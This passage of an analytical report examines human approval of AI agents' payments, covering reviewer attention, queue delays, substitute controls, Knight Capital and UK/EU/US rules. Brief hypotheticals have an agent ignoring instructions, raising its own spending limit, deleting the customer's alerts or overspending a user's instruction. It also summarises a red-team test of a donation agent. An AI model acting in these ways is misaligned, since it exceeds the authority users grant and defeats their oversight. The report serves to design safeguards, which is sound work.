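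Rare errors are also harder to catch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. The importer assumes that one payment in 500 is wrong. Checking an invoice against an order differs from searching a picture, but these results make the 80% catch rate in the break-even formula look optimistic.

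The legal scholar Ben Green draws a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't do the oversight required of them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable by promising a safeguard that doesn't work. Officials can then blame the human overseer when the system fails. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the system.

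Most of Green's cases are decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit another crime, where the overseer has no right answer to compare with the machine's. A payment is easier to judge because the order shows the price and the register shows the account. That helps, but the students in the flying experiment also had correct instruments in front of them, so Green's demand for evidence seems right for payments too. The director should find out what share of errors her reviewers catch before she relies on them.

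People seem to approve most of what AI agents ask them to approve. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission requests. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), the company found that new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

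That exchange works for code, which a programmer can usually restore, but it works badly for a bank transfer. The 93% figure also can't show whether people were careless, because it doesn't measure how many of the requests should have been refused.

### How UK financial firms oversee their agents

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports the fourth survey of the subject, which the Bank ran with the FCA. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for those 105:

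| How the firm uses agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| To support people's decisions | 80% |
| To act within predefined rules | 46% |
| To act with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| To act with broad autonomy | 2% |

Firms could report more than one use. Twice as many reported letting agents act within fixed rules as reported requiring approval for certain actions, so fixed rules seem to be the more common control on agents that act. The 2% is about two firms.

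No more than 9% of firms used agents for sensitive activities such as initiating payments or executing trades, or planned to within the next year, according to DIGIT. The survey is therefore better evidence of firms' caution than of how well people review an agent's payments.

Firms' oversight of AI is strongest before a system goes live. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that human approval, pre-deployment review and vendor checks were common, while ongoing monitoring and periodic review were much less common. DIGIT reports that around half of firms used monitoring and around half used periodic review, although 94% had a firmwide AI policy.

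According to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants from regulated firms said in late 2025 that agents challenge the whole idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. A year later, about half of the firms surveyed did not report the monitoring they would need to rely less on reviewers.

Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) stresses that its survey results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector, and that changes in the respondents and questions make comparisons with 2024 unreliable. The survey also relies on firms' descriptions of themselves. Percentages of firms don't show differences in scale, and ten respondents accounted for 43% of the AI systems reported, according to Lewis Silkin. The published accounts give no figures on how often reviewers refused a request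 or caught an error.

In October 2026 the FCA listed meaningful human oversight, as opposed to box-ticking, among its examples of good practice, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The FCA also found that some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, so they had no clear way to raise a problem when one appeared.

### Restore the reviewer's attention

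Defenders of human review reply that most of these failures come from bad working conditions, which a company can change. The evidence is encouraging, but none of it comes from staff approving an agent's payments.

The design of an approval screen can make reviewers think before they accept an AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested 199 people who made decisions about food with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it, or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately saw the answer with an explanation. The most effective designs were also the least liked. The importer could apply this by asking the reviewer to pick the right account from the supplier register before the screen shows the agent's choice. That would be tiresome 380 times a month but tolerable for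 the 60 large payments.

Sending the reviewer fewer requests probably helps too. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied alerts in doctors' computer systems and found that doctors were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. The study was observational, so difficult patients may explain part of the effect. At the importer, most requests are emails that take two minutes each and seldom matter. Approving them one after another prepares a reviewer poorly for judging a $38,400 payment, so a different person should review the emails, or the same person at a different time.

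Planting test errors makes errors less rare for the reviewer. Airports already do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007) tested several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most of them failed. However, after a short period of practice with many targets and immediate feedback, people kept finding rare ones. The practice also made them more willing to report a target, so they raised more false alarms. In a payments office, a false alarm usually leads only to a phone call.

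Suppose the director plants two false invoices a month among the 60 payments. The reviewer sees them on the normal screen, but the software can't release money for them, and it shows her afterwards whether she caught them. Each takes ten minutes to review, so the pair costs $16 in review time, plus the cost of preparing them. They should resemble real threats, such as a changed account or a price above the one on the order, because a reviewer will soon learn to spot absurd ones.

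The tests also estimate the reviewer's catch rate, which the break-even formula needs. If she catches 19 of the 24 invoices planted in a year, her true rate is probably between 60% and 90%. That range is too wide for fine adjustments, but it's enough to rule out the 20% rate at which the $10,000 limit loses money.

### Warning signs

The approval log supplies the measures of pro forma approval described earlier, and a manager can add the number of requests waiting. Each warning sign has an innocent explanation that she should rule out first:

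| Warning sign | At the importer | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals within seconds | Half of the large payments take less than 15 seconds, against a budget of ten minutes | The reviewer checked the invoice elsewhere first |
| Refusals near zero | No refusals in a year | The agent made no errors |
| Missed test errors | The reviewer approves both planted invoices in a month | Bad luck, or an unfair test |
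| A growing backlog | 19 requests arrive each day and reviewers clear 17 | A holiday or a seasonal peak |

The software should measure review time from when the reviewer opens a request, because an approval that arrives two days after the request may still have followed only four seconds of review. At 15 seconds each, the 60 large payments would take 15 minutes to review instead of ten hours. Bursts of approvals, such as 30 in the last ten minutes of a Friday, are also worth checking.

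When errors are rare, the refusal rate barely distinguishes a careful reviewer from one who approves everything. If one payment in 500 is wrong, a perfect reviewer who checks 60 payments a month would refuse an average of only 1.4 a year. A low refusal rate is stronger evidence of careless reviewing where errors are more common, such as in first payments after a supplier changes its bank details. The assumed error rate for those payments is 2%, so a hundred approvals without a refusal should prompt questions.

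Planted errors expose a careless reviewer much sooner. With two tests a month, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors will miss both only 4% of the time, while one who catches 20% will miss both 64% of the time. Missing both in one month justifies a conversation with the reviewer, and doing so two months in a row justifies changing the screen, the workload or the reviewer.

A backlog often comes before the other signs. One that grows by two requests a day reaches 40 within a month, and the reviewers will be tempted to clear it by approving faster. The director should then add reviewers or remove low-value requests. A minimum time for each approval would achieve little, because the log shows how long a page was open but not whether the reviewer was reading it.

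## Choose a substitute where approval is too slow

A backlog delays every request, including urgent ones. A supplier's quote may expire in half an hour, and a discount for early payment ends on a fixed day. Before the finance director lets the agent act alone in such cases, she should find out how long requests wait for approval and what the delay costs.

### Measure the wait

A reviewer who takes ten minutes over an average request can handle six an hour. If three arrive in an average hour, she is busy only half the time, but requests still wait because several sometimes arrive together. The simplest formula in queueing theory gives the average time from a request's arrival to the decision:

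$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

Here μ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle in an hour, and λ is the number that arrive.

| Requests arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average wait, review included |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 1 hour |
| 5.5 | 92% | 2 hours |

The wait climbs steeply as spare capacity runs out. Going from 5 to 5.5 requests an hour adds 10% to the work and doubles the wait. At 6 an hour the formula no longer applies, because the queue never stops growing.

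The formula also assumes that requests arrive independently and that most reviews are short while a few are long. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general version that works for any distribution of review times. Suppose five requests arrive an hour and reviews average ten minutes. The original formula gives an average wait of 60 minutes. If every review takes exactly ten minutes, the average wait is 35 minutes. If nine reviews in ten take five minutes and the rest take 55, it is about 91 minutes. Bursts of requests, such as a pile of invoices at the end of the month, make the wait even longer.

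Bartolucci and Vivo also calculate that a reviewer who wants to keep the whole queue moving should check less as the queue grows, letting more low- and medium-risk items through unread. They derived this from a model rather than from observing reviewers.

A company can protect its reviewers by capping the hours they spend on review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a design for controlling AI output in high-risk fields, gives the example of 100 hours a week across all of an institution's examiners. But if more work than that keeps arriving, the delay grows without limit, so the company has to decide what happens to the overflow. *Neutralizing Structural Inequality in the Nigerian FinTech Sector* (Said, 2026) simulated fraud checks on point-of-sale payments. Its system rejects a payment if the account is on the blacklist and the senior supervisor has no capacity left. The average wait was about three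 minutes, but rural payments, which went to a person more often, waited 15 minutes.

The importer's 380 monthly requests take 30 of about 160 working hours. If they arrived at random, a person who did nothing else would start on each one within two minutes, on average. The longer delays come from the reviewers' other work. A request that arrives on Friday evening also waits until Monday, however short the queue is. Two fixed review times a day would shorten most waits without removing any approvals.

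### What the wait costs

*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), a model of human review as a queue, assumes that the cost of delay rises faster and faster as the queue gets longer. For a single request at the importer, the cost is more often zero until a deadline passes. These examples use assumed amounts, except for the penalty rate, which is the usual US one:

| Deadline | Example | Cost of missing it |
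|---|---|---|
| Early-payment discount | 2% off a $40,000 invoice | $800 |
| Supplier's quote | The price of $14,000 of bearings rises by 3% | $420 |
| Tax return | 5% of $60,000 in unpaid tax for each month or part of a month | $3,000 for the first day |

The reviewer should take the request with the nearest deadline first, rather than the oldest one. An hour's wait does no harm if a discount has eight days left. This order won't shorten the average wait, but fewer requests will miss their deadlines.

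The break-even formula can include the cost of delay. At the error rates assumed earlier, reviewing a $40,000 payment to a regular supplier saves $32 on average and costs $8. If approval makes the importer miss the $800 discount more than 3% of the time, the review costs more than it saves. The first remedy is to have the agent submit the invoice for approval on the day it arrives. A substitute for approval makes sense only if the deadline is still too short.

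### Checks at the speed of a stock exchange

In securities trading, computers place orders too fast for anyone to approve each one. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which introduced the US market access rule, reports that algorithms can place more than 1,000 orders a second. If one malfunctions and nobody notices for two minutes, it can send 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A reviewer checking six orders an hour would need about ten years of full-time work to get through them.

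Some brokers had let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity, with no checks on the way. The rule ended this practice, known as naked access. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), brokers need automatic controls designed to stop an order before it reaches the market if:

- it would take the customer or the broker over a preset total of credit or capital
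- its price or size is out of range, either alone or together with other orders over a short period
- it appears to duplicate another order
- the customer may not trade that security, or the order fails another legal requirement that applies before entry

The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial checks, so it can't rely on a customer's assurance instead. It must also review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them. In June 2026 the SEC proposed repealing several other trading rules, but Morrison Foerster's *SEC proposes landmark rollback of core regulation* (2026) describes the changes to this rule as conforming amendments.

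People still approve the exceptions. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokerage industry's own regulator, distinguishes hard blocks, which keep an order from reaching the market, from soft blocks, which staff can release after a review. It is good practice for staff to record why they released the order and for a supervisor to check those reasons separately. If a firm raises a customer's limit for the day, it should restore the previous limit afterwards.

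### Knight Capital

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares failed to apply such checks. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned that function on. The old function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop in 2005 and never retested the function.

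On the morning of 1 August, 212 customer orders triggered the old function, which sent millions of orders to the market and traded 397 million shares in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old function there too. Knight had given them no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

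Knight had no ceiling on the whole firm's exposure that would automatically block further orders. It did have a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but no software enforced it. The main monitoring screen sent no alerts and didn't display the limits, so the people watching it had to remember them. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, to settle the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013).

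A limit on the importer's agent has to block the action, because a warning works only if somebody reads it. The importer could also easily add a check that stops the agent if it makes more payments than it has invoices. The SEC criticized Knight for lacking this kind of check, which compares what goes into a system with what comes out. The SEC also found that a simple second check of the software installation could have averted the disaster. A person had plenty of time to approve that change to the software, though nobody could have approved Knight's orders one by one.

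Stock trading differs from the importer's case in other ways. A broker's software can compare an order with a public market price, but a custom machine part has no such price, and an email that gives up a legal claim has neither price nor size. Knight could sell its unwanted shares, though at a heavy loss, while the importer may get nothing back from a criminal. Most importantly, the importer's agent pays only about 50 invoices a day, which is few enough for a person to approve the large ones, so the speed of stock trading is no reason to drop that approval.

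Ordinary investors can now have AI agents trade for them, which makes the two cases more alike. In June, two members of Congress asked the SEC whether it had required or recommended safeguards such as funding limits, order-size limits and trade approval (Foster and Sherman, 2026).

### Compare the substitutes

| Substitute | What it bounds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Prepaid budget | The total the agent can spend before someone refills the account | Wrong payments within the budget |
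| Approved payee list | Who can receive money | Wrong amounts and duplicates |
| Delay during which a person can cancel | Losses from errors that someone notices in time | Errors that nobody looks for |
| Later review of a sample | How long a repeated fault can continue | Most single errors |
| Refund guarantee | The payer's loss on the payments it covers | Other payments, and harm that money can't repair |
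| Emergency stop | Losses after someone uses it | Losses before that |

A budget is most reliable when the bank enforces it. The Paypers' *Papa John's, TrueLayer test AI-led Pay by Bank* (2026) describes a British pilot in which an AI agent takes a pizza order and pays from the customer's bank account. The customer sets limits for each merchant or period in advance, and the bank declines any payment above them. The agent never receives the customer's password. The bank will still pay if the agent orders the wrong pizza within the limit.

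The importer could use a cancellable delay, scheduling the agent's unreviewed payments at ten in the morning and releasing them at four. Few invoices are too urgent to wait six hours. Because each payment goes out unless someone cancels it, the delay suits only payments that would otherwise leave without any check. The importer also needs a reminder to review them, such as a midday list of the five largest payments and any unusual ones.

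The random sample of one payment in twenty has a 5% chance of including a particular wrong payment. But if 50 payments share the same fault, the sample has a 92% chance of including at least one of them.

An emergency stop must work even if the agent ignores instructions, so it should cut off the agent's access at the bank. It helps less when money leaves quickly. In the earlier example of a duplicated $9,000 invoice, the agent paid out $30,000 a minute. If staff took ten minutes to notice and stop it, $300,000 would be gone, three times the daily cap. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that in systems with several agents, oversight can become overloaded before people can intervene. The stop is more useful against slower faults and against harm that a budget doesn't limit, such as a run of wrong emails.

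Someone must also be willing to stop the agent, so the director should name several people who may do so without asking her, and have them practise. Some stops can be automatic. Knight had one that shut down certain strategies of a single trading group when losses passed a limit, but it had none for the system that failed.

### A mandate with a refund

British Direct Debit combines three of these substitutes. A payer gives an organization a mandate to collect money from a bank account repeatedly without further approval. According to Direct Debit, the organization normally gives ten working days' notice before it changes the amount, date or frequency. The payer can cancel at any time. If the organization or the bank makes an error, the payer's bank must immediately refund the payment in full. GoCardless' *The Direct Debit Guarantee in Plain English* adds that a payer who didn't receive the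 correct notice can also claim a refund.

The payer can therefore check a bank statement afterwards instead of approving each collection. If the bank refunds a payment, it can generally recover the money from the organization that collected it. The loss then falls on the party best able to get the amount right.

GoCardless, a payments company, tested this arrangement with an AI agent in the FCA's live testing programme. In September 2026 it collected what GoCardless (2026) calls the UK's first live bank payment of this kind, a donation to the anti-poverty charity Trussell. The donor talks to the charity's agent and chooses to give £5, £10 or £15 a month. According to GoCardless' *What we learned building the UK’s first agentic bank payment* (2026), the agent then opens a separate secure form, where the donor enters the bank details and confirms the mandate. The agent learns only that the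 donor has confirmed.

Employees tried to break the agent in almost 400 conversations, for example by inventing emergencies or posing as colleagues. GoCardless says the agent refused or returned to the subject of donations every time. This is encouraging, but even 400 conversations without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.75%, and criminals may try harder than employees.

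The test provides less evidence about agents that spend money on their own, because its agent worked for the charity, not the donor, and a person approved every mandate. GoCardless has published no figures on errors or refunds, and the FCA's evaluation is due in the first quarter of 2027, according to GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026). The company says today's rules work less well when an agent makes a mistake.

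The guarantee covers errors by the collecting organization or the bank. If the importer's agent signs up for the wrong electricity tariff and the supplier collects exactly what the mandate allows, neither the supplier nor the bank has clearly made an error. The public also disagrees about who should pay. In a YouGov survey of 2,184 UK adults for GoCardless (2026), 44% said the company providing the agent should put a payment mistake right, and 22% said the payer was accountable for having given permission.

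The importer could use Direct Debit for a UK office's regular bills. That wouldn't help with its bank transfers to manufacturers, which have no equivalent of the Direct Debit Guarantee.

### Why instant payments make this harder

An instant payment usually reaches the payee within seconds, and the payer's bank generally can't take it back without the other side's cooperation. This speed is a drawback for a payer who has made a mistake. *Recurring Pay by Bank hits a major milestone* (GoCardless, 2026) lists instant settlement among the merchant benefits of a newer British method that lets a business collect repeated payments directly from a customer's bank account. *GoCardless launches Recurring Pay by Bank* (Boka, 2026) reports that an industry scheme for such payments went live in June 2026.

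Fast payment weakens every remedy that acts after the money is sent. The payer can cancel the authorization in a banking app, but that stops only future payments. By the time a reviewer finds the error that evening, a criminal may already have moved the money on. An emergency stop has less time to work. A refund guarantee also becomes more expensive to offer, because whoever pays the refund is less likely to recover the money.

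Budgets and payee lists don't have this problem because they apply before the money leaves. The importer can also add a delay by holding a payment in its software for a few hours before sending it instantly. If the importer would lose 90% of a wrong payment by paying instantly, rather than 50%, the break-even amount for a regular supplier falls from $10,000 to about $5,600. The importer should then review more payments, even if it chose instant payment to save time.

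### A decision rule

The director can work through five steps when someone says that approval is too slow:

1. If the law requires a person to decide or sign, accept no substitute. Start earlier or ask for more time.
2. If a reviewer can answer before the deadline, keep the approval and move the request to the front of the queue.
3. If the company can undo an error before it does harm, let the agent act and check afterwards.
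4. If it can't, work out the most the company could lose before somebody stops the agent. If that is bearable, let the agent act within a budget and only with approved parties.
5. Otherwise wait, and accept the cost of the delay.

The largest loss in the fourth step is the agent's budget or the amount it could spend before anyone stopped it, whichever is smaller. The company can subtract whatever it is sure to recover. Knight had no effective budget, so its loss depended on how long staff took to stop the system.

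A supplier offers $14,000 of standard bearings at a price that expires in 30 minutes, and the reviewer is in a meeting for an hour. The order is above the $10,000 limit. The importer can't cancel it, but could resell the bearings at a loss of about 20%, or $2,800. On the earlier assumptions, skipping the review costs about $4.50 on average, while missing the quote costs $420. The director could therefore give the agent a separate budget of $15,000 a day for urgent orders of standard parts from regular suppliers, which would cap the loss at about $3,000 a day. The agreements with those suppliers would have to state the higher limit.

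An importer has a $38,400 invoice with a 2% discount that ends today, and the supplier changed its bank details last week. If the new account belongs to a criminal, the importer could lose nearly all of the money. At the 2% error rate assumed for such payments, a review saves about $550 on average, which is less than the $768 discount and favors paying at once. But a criminal has every reason to make a false invoice look urgent, and if urgency raises the error rate to just 3%, the review saves about $830, more than the discount. The director should have someone call the supplier today, which takes ten minutes. If nobody can, the importer should give up the discount, because otherwise any criminal could avoid review by setting a short deadline.

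Suppose the US tax return is due tomorrow and the finance director is in hospital. The agent can't sign for her, however small the tax. Another authorized officer can examine the return and sign it, or the company can file for an automatic six-month extension. The extension doesn't postpone the tax payment, so somebody still has to approve that by tomorrow. With the bearings, the agent could also ask for time, by requesting that the supplier hold its price until the reviewer is out of the meeting. That request doesn't commit the importer to anything.

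## Decide who fixes the limit

The finance director chose every limit herself, from $10,000 for a payment to $15,000 a day for urgent orders. If she chooses badly, the importer loses its own money, so she has good reason to choose well. A shopper who lets an AI agent use a bank card may not know what limit to set, and a bank that has to refund the agent's mistakes may want a lower limit than the shopper would accept. A legislature, a regulator or a payment network could fix the limit for them.

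### Four possible authors

A legislature can protect people who would never set a limit themselves. One amount in a statute would cover every bank and every agent, and shoppers would have only that amount to learn. The difficulty is choosing it. Suppose that approving a payment takes $0.50 worth of a shopper's time, the shopper never recovers half of the money in a wrong payment, and the shopper catches four errors in five. The break-even formula then gives very different limits for different agents:

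| Assumed share of payments the agent gets wrong | Break-even amount |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | $625 |
| 1% | $125 |
| 5% | $25 |

A statutory limit of $125 would make users of the best agent approve many payments that aren't worth checking. It would also let the worst agent spend up to five times its break-even amount without a check. Supporters could answer that a statute only has to set minimum protection, so legislators could choose a high limit, such as $1,000, and let cautious users lower it. That would prevent some disasters, but an agent could still spend all of a $300 bank balance without approval unless the user had set a lower limit.

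Statutes are also slow to change. The European Commission proposed new payment rules in June 2023, and most of them will probably apply only from late 2028 or early 2029, according to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026). An amount set in the original proposal would be more than five years old when it took effect. Legislators can let a regulator set the amount instead, but regulators can also fail to update it, as the US Treasury has with its cash-reporting threshold since 1972.

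A regulator learns about failures at many firms, while each firm sees mostly its own. The regulator can also publish machine-readable rules, as the UK's FCA has done since August 2026, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). If the FCA set an approval threshold, payment software could in principle adopt any change to it the same day.

But the public blames a regulator more readily for a scandal than for a million needless approvals, so the regulator may set the limit too low. UK Finance (2025), the trade body for British banks, argued that new rules should not be premature and should target specific points of uncertainty and risk. Banks have an interest in light rules. Still, most of the error rates a regulator would need to calculate a limit are missing, so it makes sense for regulators to demand them from firms before fixing an amount.

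Card networks operate in most countries, so a network could apply the same rule to an agent in Chicago and one in Paris. It can also decline a payment in under a second. Firms want some uniformity. In a survey for The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, 39% of respondents cited uncertainty about which technical standards to adopt, making it the biggest barrier to preparing for purchases by agents. This supports a common message format more than a common amount. Networks earn fees when payments go through, so they have a reason to prefer high limits. But their rules already divide many fraud losses between banks and merchants, and they could make whoever skipped an approval bear the loss. Network rules wouldn't apply to the importer's bank transfers, which don't use a card network.

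A user or firm knows what it buys and how much it can afford to lose, and it can change its limit quickly. It usually bears the losses from both the agent's mistakes and approval delays, so it has reason to balance them. But it lacks knowledge of the agent. The importer had to guess that its agent's error rate was 0.2%, and a shopper would have even less basis for a guess. Banks and agent suppliers could help by publishing error rates or suggesting a limit. Losses that fall on other people, such as the mechanic whose $900 never arrives, are harder to deal with, because a firm has little reason to count them unless the law makes it pay.

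| Who fixes the limit | Uniformity | Knowledge of the risk | Speed of revision | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | One rule for the whole country | Little about any particular agent | Years | Others |
| Regulator | One rule for the firms it supervises | Failures at many firms | Months or years | Others |
| Payment network | One rule for its own payments, across borders | Payment patterns, but not what the user wanted | Probably months | Mostly banks, merchants and cardholders |
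| User or firm | None | Its own purchases, but little about the agent's error rate | Same day | Usually the user or firm itself |

The last column deserves the most weight, because whoever sets the limit may overlook either errors or delays if they don't bear the consequences of both. A rule that users can't change is most justified when the loss falls on someone who had no say in the limit.

With agents, it isn't always clear who bears the loss. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, gives the example of a user who grants an agent a budget of £100 a month. The user hasn't authorised any specific purchase, so it is unclear what counts as an unauthorised payment and who is liable for it. The firm suggests that regulators might split authorisation into stages, starting with the user's permission for the agent to act within set limits. Under such a rule, the limit would help decide who pays, so the user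 and the bank would care much more about who chose it.

### No general approval amount so far

None of the laws, guidance and network programs described here sets an amount above which a person must approve an AI agent's act. The nearest equivalents are the European and British authentication thresholds, which apply whether or not the payer uses an agent. Such a law may still exist, since American state legislatures consider hundreds of AI bills a year, so a company should check the law where it does business.

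**United Kingdom.** The FCA asked one of its executive directors, Sheldon Mills, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030. According to his review, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (July 2026), AI will progress from assisting people to recommending actions, initiating transactions and executing decisions "within agreed parameters". Who agreed those parameters matters more as customers hand over more of these steps. The review's research included a survey of more than 5,000 consumers, and the FCA reports that one in five UK adults is already open to AI making decisions for them.

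The review makes seven recommendations, including adapting the boundary of regulation, monitoring the move to autonomous systems and laying the foundations for "agentic finance". According to The Paypers, the FCA is acting on six of them. It dropped the proposed public financial-guidance tool and will build on existing work instead.

Mills told the Financial Times that the FCA would need greater authority to keep up with AI, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). But Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee in October that the FCA's priority was to make full use of its existing powers, Legal 500 reports. The FCA therefore looks unlikely in the near term to set an amount above which an agent's action needs human approval.

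The UK Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published eight days after the review, acknowledges that the main payment rules predate AI agents and may not fully accommodate them. Question 15 asks how the rules should adapt, and whether those on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The section on agents proposes no amount above which a payment would need human approval. The government has also committed to start revoking the statutory rules on strong customer authentication so that the FCA can write rules based on outcomes. The FCA would then set some of the requirements, now in legislation, for when a person must confirm a payment.

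The FCA also plans to develop a framework for agentic finance with industry, other regulators and AI laboratories. The framework will cover agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. Identity has to come first, because a bank can't apply a special limit to agents if it can't tell an agent from its owner. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that the UK doesn't currently define agent identity, and that the Mills Review calls for firms to be able to verify both the agent and the person who granted its authority.

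*Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), dated 24 November, is the FCA's most direct statement so far. According to The Paypers, it asks firms whether they should accept an agent's payment instructions at all, or payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls. Firms should weigh the liabilities they would take on and work out how customers will get help when something goes wrong. A bank that refuses such payments has in effect set the limit at zero.

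It is less clear whether a bank may refuse agents. Freshfields (2026) asks whether the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, effectively obliges institutions to accommodate agents their customers want to use. If it does, a bank would have to set a limit for agents rather than ban them.

**European Union.** The new Payment Services Regulation lets the user choose the amount. Under the compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), every payment provider must offer its customers the option of a spending limit in their contract. The customer can choose a limit per payment or per period, and limits can differ between means of payment. The provider may not change a limit unilaterally. It must refuse any payment order that would exceed the limit, give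 the reason and explain how to change the limit.

A remote increase to the limit takes effect only after four hours, and the provider must notify the customer as soon as someone requests it. Customers can shorten the delay or opt out of it, but that change is also subject to the existing delay. Suppose an agent with access to a customer's banking app raises a €500 limit to €5,000 at two in the afternoon. The customer has until six to notice the message and stop the agent. This protection fails if the agent can read and delete the customer's messages, so the notice should go to a device the agent can't use.

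The articles on consent and spending limits do not distinguish between a payer who acts in person and one who uses an AI agent. Consent can cover a series of payments, and the payer can withdraw it for future ones. The payer and the bank can also agree that the payer will authorise a payment after the bank has made it, which amounts to later review.

One provision could weaken the instructions that users give their agents. When a licensed payment initiation service starts a payment from a customer's bank account, the bank is not allowed to verify the consent the customer gave to the service. If a customer tells an agent to spend at most €200 on shoes, and it orders a €400 pair through such a service, the bank isn't supposed to look for the mismatch. The payment would stop only if it exceeded the limit in the customer's contract with the bank, if the customer had to authenticate it and noticed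 the amount, or if the bank had another valid reason to block it.

The regulation also requires banks to give customers a dashboard of their continuing consents. The dashboard must show who has access, to which account, for what purpose and for how long. It doesn't have to show a maximum amount, which is what someone with a shopping agent would most want to see.

The regulation isn't law yet. The Paypers reports that the Council adopted its position in late October 2026 and that the European Parliament has provisionally scheduled its vote for 14 December. The economic affairs committee backed the text by 45 votes to two, and Parliament would now need an absolute majority of all its members to reject or amend it. The provisions on limits would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force. The Commission must review the regulation's scope within three years of entry into force and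 report on how the regulation as a whole is working within seven.

American financial regulators have left firms to set the approval limit. FINRA's 2026 oversight report listed agents that act without human approval or beyond their user's intended authority among the risks, and suggested that brokers consider where to put a human in the loop. Under the federal banking regulators' 2023 joint guidance on outside suppliers, a bank remains responsible for work it hands to another company. That guidance predates most payment agents and contains no approval amount. The June congressional letter to the SEC about investors' agents was an inquiry rather than a bill.

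In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover AI agents. Each financial institution would assess how much harm a system could do, how complex it is and how heavily the institution relies on it, and apply controls in proportion. Like Singapore's general framework for agents, the proposal leaves any monetary threshold for human approval to the institution.

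**Card networks.** Visa and Mastercard both announced programs for purchases by AI agents in April 2025. Both replace the card number with a token, a substitute number whose use the network can restrict. Visa said that cardholders would be able to set spending limits and conditions, and that it would help to enforce them. Mastercard said that it would register and verify agents before they could pay. In these programs, the cardholder chooses the limit, and the network identifies the agent and applies the limit. The announcements don't settle who pays when an agent stays within its limit but buys the wrong thing.

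### When an agent's supplier needs a licence

A financial regulator can inspect a company's limits only if it has authority over the company, which usually depends on whether the company needs a licence. According to The Paypers, the FCA says that calling a business a technology provider doesn't remove the need for authorisation, which depends on what the agent does. Activities that may need authorisation include payment services, credit broking and financial advice. The FCA also warns that a product can start outside regulation and come under it as the product changes.

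If a supplier sells the importer an agent that only prepares a list of payments for an employee to upload to the bank, the agent looks like ordinary software. If the supplier then adds a feature that connects to customers' bank accounts and sends the payments itself, the supplier may be providing a payment initiation service. The Treasury intends to keep payment initiation as a separate regulated activity in the UK, and to keep the boundary of regulation in legislation rather than let the FCA set it. An importer that runs the agent on its own accounts isn't providing a payment service to anyone, so it would not normally need a licence.

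The EU text makes a similar distinction. Technical services fall outside the definition of payment services if the provider never possesses the money, but the recitals state that payment initiation is not a technical service. A supplier that initiates payments can therefore need a licence even if it never holds the money. Once licensed, it may not alter the amount, the payee or any other feature of a transaction. An agent that added a €15 accessory to the basket after the customer had approved the payment would probably break that rule.

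Some suppliers might try to use the exemption for commercial agents, which covers people and companies that negotiate or conclude purchases for others. Under the recitals, a commercial agent must have an agreement to act for only the buyer or only the seller. An AI company that shops for consumers while also acting for the sellers would struggle to qualify. That restriction is sensible, because a company that works for both sides has less reason to keep the buyer's limit low.

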